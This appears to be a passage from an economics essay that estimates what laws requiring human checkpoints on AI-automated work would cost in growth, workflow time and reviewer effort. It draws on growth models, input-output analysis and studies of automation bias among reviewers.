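The automation rate is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. At 1.7%, the figure for private business, Φ is (0.5 + 1.43 × 1.7)/3, or about 1. At 4%, the figure for the computer industry, Φ is about 2. The slow version was above the threshold in the January draft but is just below it in the March draft, so the paper's forecasts for the next few decades are much firmer than those for the next century.

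The slow version's 75 years of low cost don't apply to every checkpoint. In the model, the tasks left to people are the ones machines do worst, such as calming a patient with dementia through a confused night. Firms would keep people on those tasks for decades even without a legal requirement. But a legal checkpoint may cover a task that machines can already do, such as renewing a prescription, in which case the gap between person and machine starts to widen now.

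The benefits of a check may also come early. Jones argues that weak links delay the gains from AI but can bring the dangers forward, because breaking one link is enough to do great damage. Someone who uses AI to break into the financial system doesn't have to wait for the rest of the economy to be automated. A checkpoint that prevents such an attack could therefore be most valuable in the early years, when it also costs the least.

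### If automation had stopped in 1950

Jones and Tonetti also ask what would have happened if no new task had passed from people to machines after 1950. In this scenario, machines keep improving at their historical pace, but only at the roughly one-third of tasks they already did. The private business sector would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. Compounded, productivity would have risen by about 12% instead of 140%.

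The reason is again that whatever becomes abundant earns a falling share of income. If machines had kept getting better at a fixed list of tasks, those tasks would have become so cheap that further improvement hardly mattered. Capital's share of income would have dropped to almost nothing, but it was 42% in 2023.

This is a warning about rules that protect human work in general. It applies much less to one narrow checkpoint, which leaves machines free to take over everything around it. The 87% also rests on uncertain data. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in different years. In their January draft, they called this the key "weak link" in their results. If the true automation rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improve falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.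 The loss is 57% with σ at 0.1 and 134% with σ at 0.5. The 134% figure is hard to believe, because it would mean that productivity fell for 73 years while every machine got better.

### A ceiling on output

The model lets the economy cut back slightly on any task that becomes expensive, but a strict legal requirement may not allow this. In a hypothetical economy (not one of Jones and Tonetti's), review takes 1% of all working hours, every unit of output needs the same amount of review, and reviewers never get faster. Even if machines did all the other work and every worker became a reviewer, the workers could review only 100 times today's output. Output would reach that ceiling in about 25 years if it grew at 20% a year, or about 230 years at 2%.

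Growth would slow long before then, because review would take more and more people away from other work. The table shows review's share of working hours if productivity in all other work rises at a steady rate. The rule reduces output by the same percentage, since without it those people could be making something else.

| Years from now | Other work improves 2% a year | Other work improves 20% a year |
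|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1.2% | 5.9% |
| 20 | 1.5% | 28% |
| 30 | 1.8% | 71% |

At historical rates of growth, a government could keep this requirement unchanged for a generation and barely notice the effect. If growth were 20%, it would have to change the requirement or give up much of that growth.

Reviewing only a sample raises the limit on growth. If reviewers check one unit in ten, the most Utah plans to check in the last phase of its prescription pilot, the economy can grow 1,000-fold before reaching the limit. At 20% annual growth, sampling at that rate adds only 13 years, because output grows tenfold in that time. Doubling the speed of each review adds less than four years.

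Requiring a fixed number of checks removes the ceiling. To measure an error rate of around 1% to within 0.2 percentage points, with 95% confidence, an auditor needs about 9,500 randomly chosen cases, whether the total is a million or a billion. Review then becomes what the economist Pascual Restrepo calls supplementary work, which can stay the same size while the economy grows, instead of bottleneck work, which has to grow with it. But a fixed sample can easily miss rare disasters. If one case in a million goes catastrophically wrong, 9,500 checks have less than a 1% chance of including one.

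The ceiling also applies to the number of things that need review, which doesn't always rise as the economy grows. If a factory makes the same number of engines but each is worth twice as much, the value of its output doubles while the inspector's workload may stay the same. A rule that requires approval for each new engine design will usually last longer than one that requires approval for each engine.

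### Are the forecasts too slow?

Many people who work on AI expect much faster growth than these models produce. Coey (2026) points out in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that a growth economist would have recognised every part of Jones and Tonetti's model ten years ago. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task, but real firms would aim their research at whichever task was holding them back, because the reward for improving it would be enormous. The model also leaves out AI that specifically improves AI, and digital workers whose numbers can grow as fast as firms invest in them, and its parameters come from decades when neither existed.

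Bayesian Investor accepts much of the model but thinks automation will happen far sooner. The blog predicts that general-purpose robots will match a typical human worker around the end of this decade, and that growth will reach at least 30% a year by 2040. After that, σ would stop mattering for human labour, because the remaining weak links would be things like energy supply. The blog is right that Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, could hardly show the effect of recent AI. Its own case rests on the rapid rise in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, but METR measures this mainly on software, so extending the trend to physical work such as rewiring an old house is a guess.

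Other optimists dispute the value of σ. Matthew Barnett estimated in 2025 how much output would rise if AI increased the remote workforce 1,000-fold. It would rise 300-fold if the elasticity between remote and other work were 10, but only 1.5- to 3-fold if it were 0.5. *Comment on Barnett 2025* objects that economists have only observed small shifts towards remote work, and that an elasticity can start high and then fall quickly. For example, an office can easily replace its first few in-person meetings with video calls, but will find the last few much harder to replace, especially if they involve physical work such as repairs.

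Jones's reply about speed relies mostly on historical examples. Driverless cars completed a desert race run by the American defence research agency DARPA in 2005, and more than 20 years later they are still spreading. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their job.

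These examples show that a working machine can take decades to change an industry, but AI that can learn many jobs may spread faster than a car that can only drive. The critics seem right that the case for slow change relies too heavily on the past. They are less convincing when they predict a date for the end of human bottlenecks.

For a legal checkpoint, though, most of their arguments point towards a higher cost. Research aimed at a bottleneck helps only if firms are allowed to use the result. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that improve as they gather data. In the model, when tasks are complements, capital flows towards the tasks with the least data, and automation spreads quickly enough to outweigh Baumol's cost disease. But more data does not give a machine the legal right to sign a prescription. If the optimists are right, technical bottlenecks will disappear one by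 one and legal ones will remain, while the economy around them grows much faster.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) let readers change the assumed speed of AI in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a September working paper from the Anthropic Institute. They set σ at 0.5 and follow three scenarios to the start of 2030, without saying how likely each one is.

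| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the work people did in 2024 that AI performs or assists | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP growth that year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Wages in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in all other jobs, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Jones worked on both papers, but the economy grows more than twice as fast in 2030 in the extreme scenario as in the fast version of his model with Tonetti. Most of the difference comes from the assumed pace of automation. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI was involved in only about 1.4% of this work in mid-2026, so the extreme scenario requires a twentyfold increase in three and a half years. But the model leaves out advances in robotics and any speedup in automation from faster research, so growth could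 also be higher than it predicts.

The productivity gain is roughly labour's share of income, times the share of work that AI touches, times the saving on each piece of work. In the substantial scenario that is 0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45, or 3.2%. The 0.45 is in logarithms and equals a 36% fall in costs. The gain is the same whether AI works alone or helps a person, if the saving is the same. Requiring a human therefore reduces the gain only by reducing the saving. If mandatory review cut the saving from 36% to 30% on every task that AI touched, the gain would fall from 3.2% to about 2.6%.

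Even in the extreme scenario, the hypothetical economy would not be near its ceiling by 2030. Output would be 49% higher than in 2024, so review that took 1% of working hours in 2024 would need about 1.5% of the 2024 total. If output then kept growing 15.4% a year with the same workforce, it would reach the ceiling in the late 2050s.

Judging by the wage figures, some checkpoints could even become cheaper to staff for a while, the reverse of Baumol's cost disease. Baumol's musicians become expensive because they have better-paid jobs to go to. In the extreme scenario, cognitive workers lose those alternatives as their wages fall and nearly one in five is unemployed. A checkpoint that a displaced accountant or programmer could staff after a short course would have plenty of cheap applicants, but one that requires climbing a pylon or inspecting a roof would have to compete for workers whose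 pay had risen by a third.

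## Which industries' checkpoints are expensive, and which are cheap?

Keeping people on a task can hold back the economy only if growth needs more of that task. Most other growth would soon stop if the number of power stations never rose again. Factories would keep expanding without more waiters, though people would eat out less than they wanted to.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, defines this difference formally. Work is a *bottleneck* if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of that work or the value of an extra unit of it, and *supplementary* if output can grow without limit while both stay bounded. His examples of bottlenecks include producing energy, moving goods, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science. He classes hospitality, design, customer support, judicial work and perhaps his own job, academic economics, as supplementary.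 He argues that people value these things but wouldn't treat a reduced supply as a crisis.

Restrepo offers the lists only as illustrations, and some entries are debatable. For example, courts enforce the loan contracts that finance power stations, so an economy that grew a hundredfold might need far more judging. He also counts decision-making as a bottleneck, and most checkpoints are decisions.

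### Why a free market automates every bottleneck

Restrepo assumes that AI becomes able to do every kind of work, given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. The amount of any one kind of work that gets done is

X = L + Q/α,

where L is the work people do, Q is the computing power firms devote to it, and α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of human work. For a good therapist α might be enormous, but Restrepo assumes that it is never infinite.

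His proof first shows that output can grow without limit, because the economy could always spread its computing power evenly over every kind of work, and doubling the computing power would then double what the machines produce. He then shows that machines must eventually do some of the work at any bottleneck. If the economy needs ever more of that work, a fixed population can't supply enough. If instead each extra unit becomes ever more valuable, it must eventually be worth more than the computing power needed to produce it, because the value of computing power in other uses stops rising once the AI techniques have matured. Firms then switch to machines. People may keep doing the same work alongside the machines, but the only work firms leave entirely to them is supplementary work that isn't worth the computing power.

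A mandate blocks the switch by, in effect, setting α to infinity for one task, however good the machines are. If that task is a bottleneck, either output hits a ceiling or the value of the mandated work rises without limit. Suppose the mandated work makes up 10% of costs and stays fixed in amount while everything else grows 100-fold. Without the mandate, output would also grow 100-fold.

| σ between mandated work and everything else | Output grows | Value of an extra hour of mandated work grows | Later effect |
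|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9-fold | 84-fold | Output never exceeds 10 times its old level |
| 1 | 63-fold | 63-fold | Growth stays a tenth slower |
| 2 | 83-fold | 9-fold | Growth recovers, but output stays up to 19% lower |

All three rows fit Restrepo's definition of a bottleneck, so the definition alone doesn't determine how much a mandate on a task would cost. In his model, people's wages can't permanently exceed the cost of the computing power that would replace them. A mandate removes that limit, so people who staff a checkpoint on bottleneck work could become extremely well paid.

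A mandate on supplementary work may cost nothing, because firms might have left that work to people anyway. If machines would otherwise have taken it over, the mandate has a cost, but the economy can still grow.

### The industries that build more industry

Restrepo's theory doesn't measure which industries are bottlenecks. One way to find out is to ask what an economy would have to produce in order to copy itself as fast as possible. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, does this in a series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026). He takes the US input-output tables for 2017, which cover 398 industries, and replaces every worker with robots and computers. Each industry's output then has to cover the materials that other industries use up, replacements for worn-out equipment, and new equipment:

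x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

Here x lists the output of each industry. A, D and B give the materials, replacements and equipment needed per dollar of output, and g is the growth rate. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the largest possible g and the mix of industries that achieves it.

Suppose a machine shop owns machines worth $100 and makes $80 worth of new ones a year. After spending $20 on materials and $4 on repairs, it can add $56 worth of machines, so it grows at 56% a year and doubles in about 15 months. Binder finds the same rate for the whole American economy at factories' current operating hours. If the factories ran around the clock, stopping only for maintenance, output would double in under 11 months. For most other rich countries, he finds doubling times of 1 to 1.8 years, before adding the cost of robots and computers.

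The mix that grows fastest looks very different from today's economy.

| Industry | Share of output today | Share in the fastest-growing mix |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |

In the fastest-growing mix of industries, construction, machinery and metals together rise from 7% of output to half, while robot factories account for only 1.4%. Binder warns that prices would change too much for the exact shares to mean much, but the direction matters for checkpoints. A rule that wastes a tenth of machinery makers' output wastes little of the economy's output today because the industry is small. In the fastest-growing mix, it would waste about 16 times as large a share. A government that ranked its checkpoints by each industry's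 current sales would worry about restaurants before machine shops, which is the wrong order for a fast-growing economy.

Hospitals matter very little to growth in physical output, which is what Binder (2026) measures in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. He calls it irrelevant whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters. But most people would rather have a good hospital than another machine-tool factory. They could have some of both, because the economy would still double every 20 months if it reinvested only half its output.

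All these rates depend on strong assumptions. AI has to be able to do every job, including physical work, and no law can require a person anywhere. The economy doesn't trade, and it uses the production methods of 2017. The fastest rates also require it to reinvest everything it makes.

A commenter on the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suspected that advanced chips would limit growth, because chip-making is complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment the economy would need, but he accepted that his industry categories might be too broad to show a bottleneck. Another reader asked who would buy all the output, since people don't want a new car every other day. The best reply was that rival countries or companies might keep building to stay ahead of one another, which is plausible but has little to do with input-output tables.

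The chip objection is more relevant to checkpoints, because chips, like electricity, are hard to replace.

### Approving a power station and running one

Today's economy makes too few machines to grow at the maximum rate, so it would have to rebuild itself first. Machinery and metals could double within months because they start small. Electricity and other utilities would be the slowest of the industries that matter most, because they are already large and need a lot of equipment per dollar of sales. Binder puts the first doubling of electricity generation at about four years. His model gives 2.4 years for utilities if all equipment runs around the clock and 4.1 to 4.3 years at today's hours.

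Those figures assume that new equipment starts working as soon as a factory has made it. If all new equipment takes six months to come into use, the 2.4 years become 4.1, and if it takes a year, they become 5.6. A six-month wait adds 20 months because it recurs along the supply chain. The turbine factory has to wait for its machine tools before it can make the turbine, and the power station then has to wait for the turbine.

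A rule that makes every new power station, factory and steel mill wait for a person's approval could therefore cost a great deal, even if each approval takes someone only an afternoon. The same economy could keep people in the control rooms of its existing power stations without slowing construction.

How much a wait costs also depends on how fast the economy would otherwise grow. In the simplest case, with one industry and a wait of τ years before new equipment starts working, the growth rate g solves

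g = a × e^(−gτ),

where a is the growth rate without the wait. In an economy that would otherwise double in 10.5 months, a one-month wait for approval reduces growth by about 6%. In one that would otherwise double in 13 days, the same wait more than halves it.

The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that a solar power system could reproduce itself in 13 days if engineers designed it to be light, cheap and short-lived. The design needs a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and Binder treats the result as an upper limit on growth. At that speed, delays of a few days at each link in the supply chain would take longer than the physical processing.

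With current production methods, energy also limits growth more than any other industry. A grid of today's solar panels would need 1.6 years to produce enough to replace its own equipment, counting everything its suppliers use, while machine-tool makers need about a month. Yet even if energy were free, the economy's maximum growth rate would rise only from 1.15 a year (doubling in seven months) to about 1.5, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

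Regulation appears in the series mainly as a source of delay. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth* (2026), a summary of an interview with Binder, lists among its topics the economy doubling roughly every year "even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation". Binder's calculations partly support this, since the economy would still double in 17 months if new structures stood idle for two years on average and new equipment for about five weeks.

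But a rule that requires a person for every unit of output is different, because the number of people doesn't double every year. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, since everyone freed from the other 19 tasks could help. With output doubling every year, that takes a little over four years. Those workers couldn't help if the law required a licensed specialist. Binder also expects engineers to have automated the last tasks by then, but that wouldn't help if the law still required a person to do them.

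### Could heavy industry leave the rest behind?

Heavy industry might grow without hospitals and restaurants if they matter so little to its growth. An economy resembles a web in which some industries trade mostly with one another, but many estimates of AI's effect treat it as a single production line, where the slowest step limits everything. During the industrial revolution, factory output multiplied without a matching increase in lawsuits or haircuts. Mines, smelters, machine shops, power stations and robot factories could form a group that sells mainly to itself, and human checkpoints in other industries would hardly slow it down.

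Suppose such a group makes $5 of every $100 of sales in the economy, and spends 2% of that, or 10 cents, on things it can't make, such as advanced chips and legal advice. After growing 50-fold, the group would need $5 worth of these things, which the rest of the economy could probably supply. But if a checkpoint limits the supply of an essential one to twice today's level, the group can only double in size.

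The main objection is that industries are tightly interconnected. Nearly every industry depends on steel, concrete and copper wire, either directly or through a few suppliers, and the makers of those things rely on hundreds of other suppliers. A group that made all its own basic supplies at competitive prices would need an economy about as varied as a large country's. Some of the work is also hard to automate. For example, people still fit the wiring in cars because robots handle flexible parts poorly, although manufacturers can redesign some products to use rigid parts.

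The objection is convincing against the idea that heavy industry could separate completely from the rest of the economy. Even in Binder's fastest-growing mix, more than a third of output comes from outside robot factories, data centres and the six industries in the table. But heavy industry can still grow faster than everything else if it buys little from the slow industries, or has alternatives when they can't keep up.

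*Data-Driven Automation* describes another way the economy could split. In the model, machines improve with data. Tasks in the "core", such as software, share data easily, while tasks in the "periphery" receive little. Machines in the core improve quickly, so capital earns more there and firms have less reason to invest in automating the periphery. Stronger data-sharing within the core can therefore delay automation in the periphery.

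This delay depends on σ, however. Firms begin to automate the periphery when machines there reach a productivity of

constant × C^((σ−1)/σ),

where C is the productivity of machines in the core. If σ is 2, quadrupling C doubles the productivity that machines in the periphery must reach. If σ is 0.5, quadrupling C cuts it to a quarter, because Baumol's cost disease makes the people working in the periphery expensive. Since σ between broad groups of tasks is probably below one, rapid growth in software and factories would make firms keener to replace people in hospitals and offices.

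In this model, people's work also produces data, so workers help train the machines that replace them. Similarly, a checkpoint reviewer who records 10,000 approvals and refusals, with reasons, could be creating a good training set for an automated reviewer.

### Six checkpoints compared

A checkpoint's cost depends on the size of the industry, how much of its work the rule preserves, how long other work has to wait, and whether buyers have alternatives. The table compares six hypothetical rules on these factors. The numbers are illustrative round figures, plausible for a rich country, not measurements. The direct cost is the industry's Domar weight times the share of its costs that the rule preserves, assuming machines could otherwise do the work for almost nothing.

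| Checkpoint | Domar weight | Share of costs preserved | Direct cost, share of GDP | Delay | Alternatives for buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators monitor the electricity grid | 0.02 | 0.1% | 0.002% | None in normal running | Almost none |
| Every lorry has a driver | 0.02 | 35% | 0.7% | Daily rest periods | Some rail |
| An engineer releases each batch of chips or machines | 0.03 | 1% | 0.03% | One day a batch | Imports |
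| Hospital wards have a minimum number of nurses | 0.05 | 30% | 1.5% | None if fully staffed | Few for patients |
| A judge decides every court case | 0.003 | 20% | 0.06% | Months | Settlement, arbitration |
| A person supervises every restaurant kitchen | 0.05 | 5% | 0.25% | None | Cooking at home |

The grid has the cheapest checkpoint, even though its failure would do the most damage. Suppose a control room needs 30 people to staff six desks day and night, at $150,000 a year each, or $4.5 million in total. If the grid delivers an average of five gigawatts at $100 a megawatt-hour, its annual sales are about $4.4 billion, and the operators cost about 0.1% of that. If the grid grew tenfold, it might need only a few more desks. In Restrepo's terms, electricity is a bottleneck, but monitoring it could be supplementary.

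A shortage of operators would still be dangerous, because the grid can't easily do without them, but employing twice as many to guard against one would cost only another 0.002% of GDP. The form of the rule matters much more than the number of staff. Supply and demand on a grid have to match from second to second, so a rule that made an operator approve every adjustment would shut the grid down.

Freight has the same Domar weight, but the driver rule costs 350 times as much because the number of drivers rises with the number of lorries. If one person could supervise 20 lorries remotely, the direct cost would fall from 0.7% of GDP to 0.035%. Requiring a driver also limits how long a lorry can run. In the United States, drivers can generally drive for no more than 11 hours before taking ten hours off, so a lorry with one driver stands idle for more than half the day. For factories, Binder calculates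 that moving from today's hours to round-the-clock operation raises the maximum growth rate from 56% to 79% a year. A rule that requires a person on site could remove much of that gain if firms can't find anyone for the night shift, but very little of it if one supervisor is enough.

In chipmaking, the delay from requiring an engineer's approval depends on where in the process it is required. Making a chip takes hundreds of steps over several months, so a one-day wait at the end hardly matters. A one-day wait at each of 500 steps would add more than 16 months.

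The nursing rule has the highest direct cost in today's GDP, but it would barely affect the growth of heavy industry, because hospital care isn't an input to products like steel. Whether current GDP or future industrial capacity matters more depends on what people want from growth. The table also leaves out any benefit the nurses provide to patients, which is the reason for having the rule.

The court rule appears cheap overall, but its cost varies widely between cases. When a judge takes six months to decide a divorce, the couple suffers, but the delay doesn't hold up any factory. When a judge takes a year to decide whether a power line may cross a farm, everyone who would have used the electricity bears the cost. If the line would carry half a gigawatt on average, and its power is $20 a megawatt-hour cheaper than the alternative, the delay costs about $88 million, compared with perhaps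 $50,000 for the judge's time on the case.

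## What does a checkpoint cost a workflow, and does it catch errors?

Most checkpoints come partway through a longer process, so their cost also depends on the steps around them. An insurance claim may pass through a document check, a damage estimate, a fraud screen and a payment. If software can do all four, requiring a person to approve the damage estimate interrupts a process that could otherwise run without stopping.

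Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model what such an interruption costs a firm. A person can do a step by hand, or AI can do it and a person checks the result. When AI does several steps in a row, the person needs to check only the last one. Demirer and colleagues call this unbroken run an AI chain. If the final result is wrong, the AI repeats the whole chain, so the expected human time is

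time for one check ÷ (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ),

where q₁ is the chance that the AI gets step 1 right. A longer chain fails more often, but it doesn't need any more checks.

One of their examples has three steps. The first takes a person 25 minutes, and AI gets it right 95% of the time. The second takes a person six minutes, and AI gets it right only 30% of the time. The third takes a person four minutes to check, and AI gets it right 90% of the time. If the firm considers each step separately, a person does the first two and checks the third, for a total of 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three and a person checks only the final result, human time falls to 15.6 minutes, even though the AI needs about four attempts on average.

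On these figures, a law that requires a person to do the second step adds almost 20 minutes of human time, because it breaks the chain and brings the total back up to 35.4 minutes. A law that only requires a person to approve the step, at 3.5 minutes a check, adds about a minute, for a total of 16.7 minutes.

### Ten steps, three ways to check them

Suppose AI does ten steps in sequence. Each step takes three minutes, and the AI gets it right 98% of the time. Each check takes five minutes, plus an hour's wait for the reviewer.

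| | Check after every step | Check after steps 5 and 10 | Check after step 10 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks per case, including repeats | 10.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Reviewer's time per case | 51 minutes | 11 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Total time, including waits | 11.6 hours | 3 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Reviewer's time if AI gets each step right only 80% of the time | 63 minutes | 31 minutes | 47 minutes |

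A law that requires a check after step 5 of a ten-step workflow nearly doubles the reviewer's time, because the firm still has to check the work at the end. If the firm dropped the final check to save time, nobody would check the last five steps.

With less reliable AI, the middle check saves time, because the reviewer catches an early mistake before the AI builds on it. The two designs take the same amount of time when the AI gets each step right about 87% of the time. Below that, the firm would choose the middle check anyway, so the law adds no time. Above it, the firm keeps the check only because the law requires it.

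A required check can therefore start adding human time quite suddenly as AI improves. In another of Demirer and colleagues' examples, one step is much harder for AI than the next. A rule that requires a human check between them adds no human time until AI gets the hard step right about 40% of the time, because the firm would have a person do that step anyway. When AI gets it right 57% of the time, the rule adds 38% to the human time, and at 90% it adds 76%.

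The order of the steps also affects the total time. In a third example, AI is fairly good at two of four steps. If those two steps are separated, the plan that takes the least time is for people to do all four, in 28 minutes. If they are next to each other, AI can do both with one check, and the total falls to 24.2 minutes. A firm could sometimes reduce the time a mandatory human step adds by moving it to the beginning or end of the process.

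Some of the model's assumptions favour checking only at the end. In the model, the reviewer always notices a mistake, takes no longer to check ten steps than one, and can always have the AI try again. Demirer and colleagues note that longer chains would still be worthwhile if each extra step added a little checking time. But if step 5 transfers money abroad or starts an operation on a patient, a check after step 10 comes too late to prevent it.

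Some evidence suggests that firms already use AI in this way. Across more than 850 American occupations, the average run of tasks done with AI is 1.45 tasks long, longer than chance would produce. A task is four to six percentage points more likely to be done with AI if a neighbouring task is, after allowing for differences between kinds of work. However, the data on AI use come from conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, not from observing firms, and the order of the tasks is a language model's estimate. A smaller dataset, in which practitioners recorded the order, also shows less AI use where the steps suited to AI are scattered. Demirer and colleagues present these results as associations, not effects. Because the runs are so short, a check in the middle of a process rarely interrupts much today, and most of its cost is still to come.

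### When the reviewer can't keep up

In an eight-hour day, the reviewer in the ten-step example can finish 78 cases if she checks only the end, 43 if she checks twice, and nine if she checks every step. If the AI produces 60 cases a day, she can keep up with one check per case. With two, she falls behind by about 17 cases a day, and after 20 working days about 330 cases are waiting, more than seven days' work. If she has to check every step, about 1,000 are waiting by then, which is five months' work.

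Once cases arrive faster than a reviewer can clear them, the queue keeps growing and there is no average wait to calculate. Even a reviewer who normally keeps up can take a long time to recover from one day's absence. If 60 cases arrive daily and she can clear 78, she works off the backlog in just over three days. If 75 arrive, it takes her more than four weeks.

The firm could hire more reviewers. It would need between six and seven to check every step of 60 cases a day. Otherwise, its one reviewer will be under pressure to read faster. To do all the checks alone, she would have to spend 47 seconds on each instead of five minutes. Either way, the firm's records would show a human approval after every step.

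### The last human task

A person's work can also become more valuable as machines take over the tasks around it. The economist Michael Kremer provided a way to calculate this in 1993, which he named after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In its simplest form, his production function is

output = value of a perfect product × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ,

where each q is now the quality of one task, from 0 to 1. Because the qualities multiply, one bad task can ruin the whole product. Ten tasks done at 99% quality give 90% of the full value, but ten done at 95% give only 60%.

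In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) add a worker who divides a fixed amount of time between her tasks. When machines take over some of them, she can spend longer on the rest. Suppose the finished product is worth $1,000 and machines raise the quality of nine of its ten tasks from 95% to 99%. One percentage point of quality on the last task then rises in value from $6.30 to $9.14, and she can spend the whole hour on that task instead of six minutes. Gans and Goldfarb find that partial automation can raise workers' income for this reason.

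She gets that extra time only if her employer lets her keep it. If it gives her ten products an hour instead of one, she still has six minutes for each.

The value of checking a machine's work also depends on how often the machine is wrong. If the AI is wrong in a share p of cases and the reviewer catches a share c of its mistakes, she prevents errors in p × c of all cases. Suppose she catches 80% of mistakes, and each mistake would cost $10,000. If the AI is wrong once in 1,000 cases, her check is worth $8 per case, enough to justify the $5 cost of a doctor's check in the earlier prescription example. If the AI is wrong once in 10,000 cases, the same check is worth 80 cents. Better machines make the last human task less valuable if the person only repeats what the machine has done, but more valuable if she contributes something of her own, such as noticing that a patient has lost a lot of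 weight since the last visit.

### Do reviewers notice mistakes?

The 80% is hypothetical, and in experiments reviewers often do much worse. People tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, which researchers call automation bias. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions they were told came from an AI system. The experimenters deliberately made the suggestion wrong for 12 of the 40 test images. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of images correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong, a result cited in *The Institutional Window* (2026). Even among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

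Knowing about the problem doesn't seem to be enough to prevent it, though Article 14 of the EU's AI Act expects overseers to be aware of it. A trial covered in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) found that wrong advice from an AI model misled even doctors trained in AI. Sánchez warns that much of the evidence of harm comes from small or artificial studies. Real screening systems also make mistakes far less often than the one in Dratsch's experiment. That could mean fewer harmful suggestions, but it also gives readers less reason to be suspicious.

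A reviewer can also fail to benefit from correct advice. In the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis in Sánchez's review, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, against 74% for doctors without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 92%. The trial shows that adding a human to a good system can make the result worse, but it used written cases instead of real patients, so it can't show that hospitals would do better without the doctor.

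Reviewers can miss much more when they supervise AI agents, since an agent may take dozens of actions before anyone looks. Mitchell and colleagues describe research in which experienced programmers took shortcuts when supervising coding agents. Some treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, or assumed that code was correct because it passed its tests. Programmers also became too distant from the code to find and fix even simple problems. This evidence describes how people supervise agents but, unlike the mammography experiment, doesn't measure how many errors they miss.

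Long use of AI may also weaken the skills reviewers need. In one study in Sánchez's review, doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopy patients before their clinics adopted AI and 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomized, so some other change between the two periods could explain the drop.

*The Institutional Window* models this loss of skill. A worker learns when she deals with a machine's failure and gets rusty when she leaves the work to it. To keep her skill, the share of cases she must work through without relying on the machine is at least

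γ / (φπ + γ),

where π is how often the AI fails, φ is how fast she learns from failures and γ is how fast her skill fades. If φ and γ are equal, AI that fails 10% of the time requires her to work through 91% of cases herself, and AI that fails 1% of the time requires 99%. That would remove most of the saving from using AI.

However, those shares assume that she learns nothing from a case the machine got right. In an extension in the same paper, the required share falls to about 65% if she learns half as much from such a case as from a failure, and making the AI more reliable hardly changes that figure. The lower figure seems more plausible, because a radiologist who examines a healthy scan properly surely learns something.

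### Paying someone to stay alert

Even a skilled reviewer may stop looking carefully if she almost never finds an error. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on what they call the human-AI contracting paradox, in which keeping a person vigilant costs more as AI gets more reliable.

Suppose checking a case properly takes $1 worth of effort more than clicking "approve", and catches 80% of errors. The firm can't see how hard the reviewer is trying, so it pays her a bonus for each case that turns out to be correct. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, checking raises her chance of the bonus by eight percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least $12.50 to make checking worth her effort. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, it has to be $125, and at 0.1% it has to be $1,250. She would get this bonus for almost every case, including those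 she approved without checking.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that this problem extends beyond simple bonuses. If pay rises in proportion to accuracy, the cost of maintaining a given level of effort grows at least as fast as 1/p as the AI's error rate, p, falls. With any other payment based only on accuracy, the cost still grows without limit, though possibly much more slowly. As the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, the minimum cost for a reviewer who doesn't mind risk rises 100-fold in the first case and threefold in the second.

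These proofs assume the firm can't fine anyone. With an error rate of 0.1%, a $1,250 fine for each missed error would motivate the reviewer as strongly as the bonus, and she would rarely have to pay it. A doctor's legal liability works in a similar way. But if the AI were wrong once in a million cases, the fine would have to be $1.25 million, more than most reviewers could pay. The model also leaves out the reasons other than money that many people have for working carefully. The Wharton article argues that professional norms alone won't keep people attentive when AI rarely fails, and the radiology results give that some support.

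According to the Wharton article, a firm facing this problem may delay using better AI, rely entirely on AI, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. A legal checkpoint rules out relying entirely on AI. But the firm can still employ a reviewer and give her no reason to check the AI's work, which is probably the cheapest way to comply.

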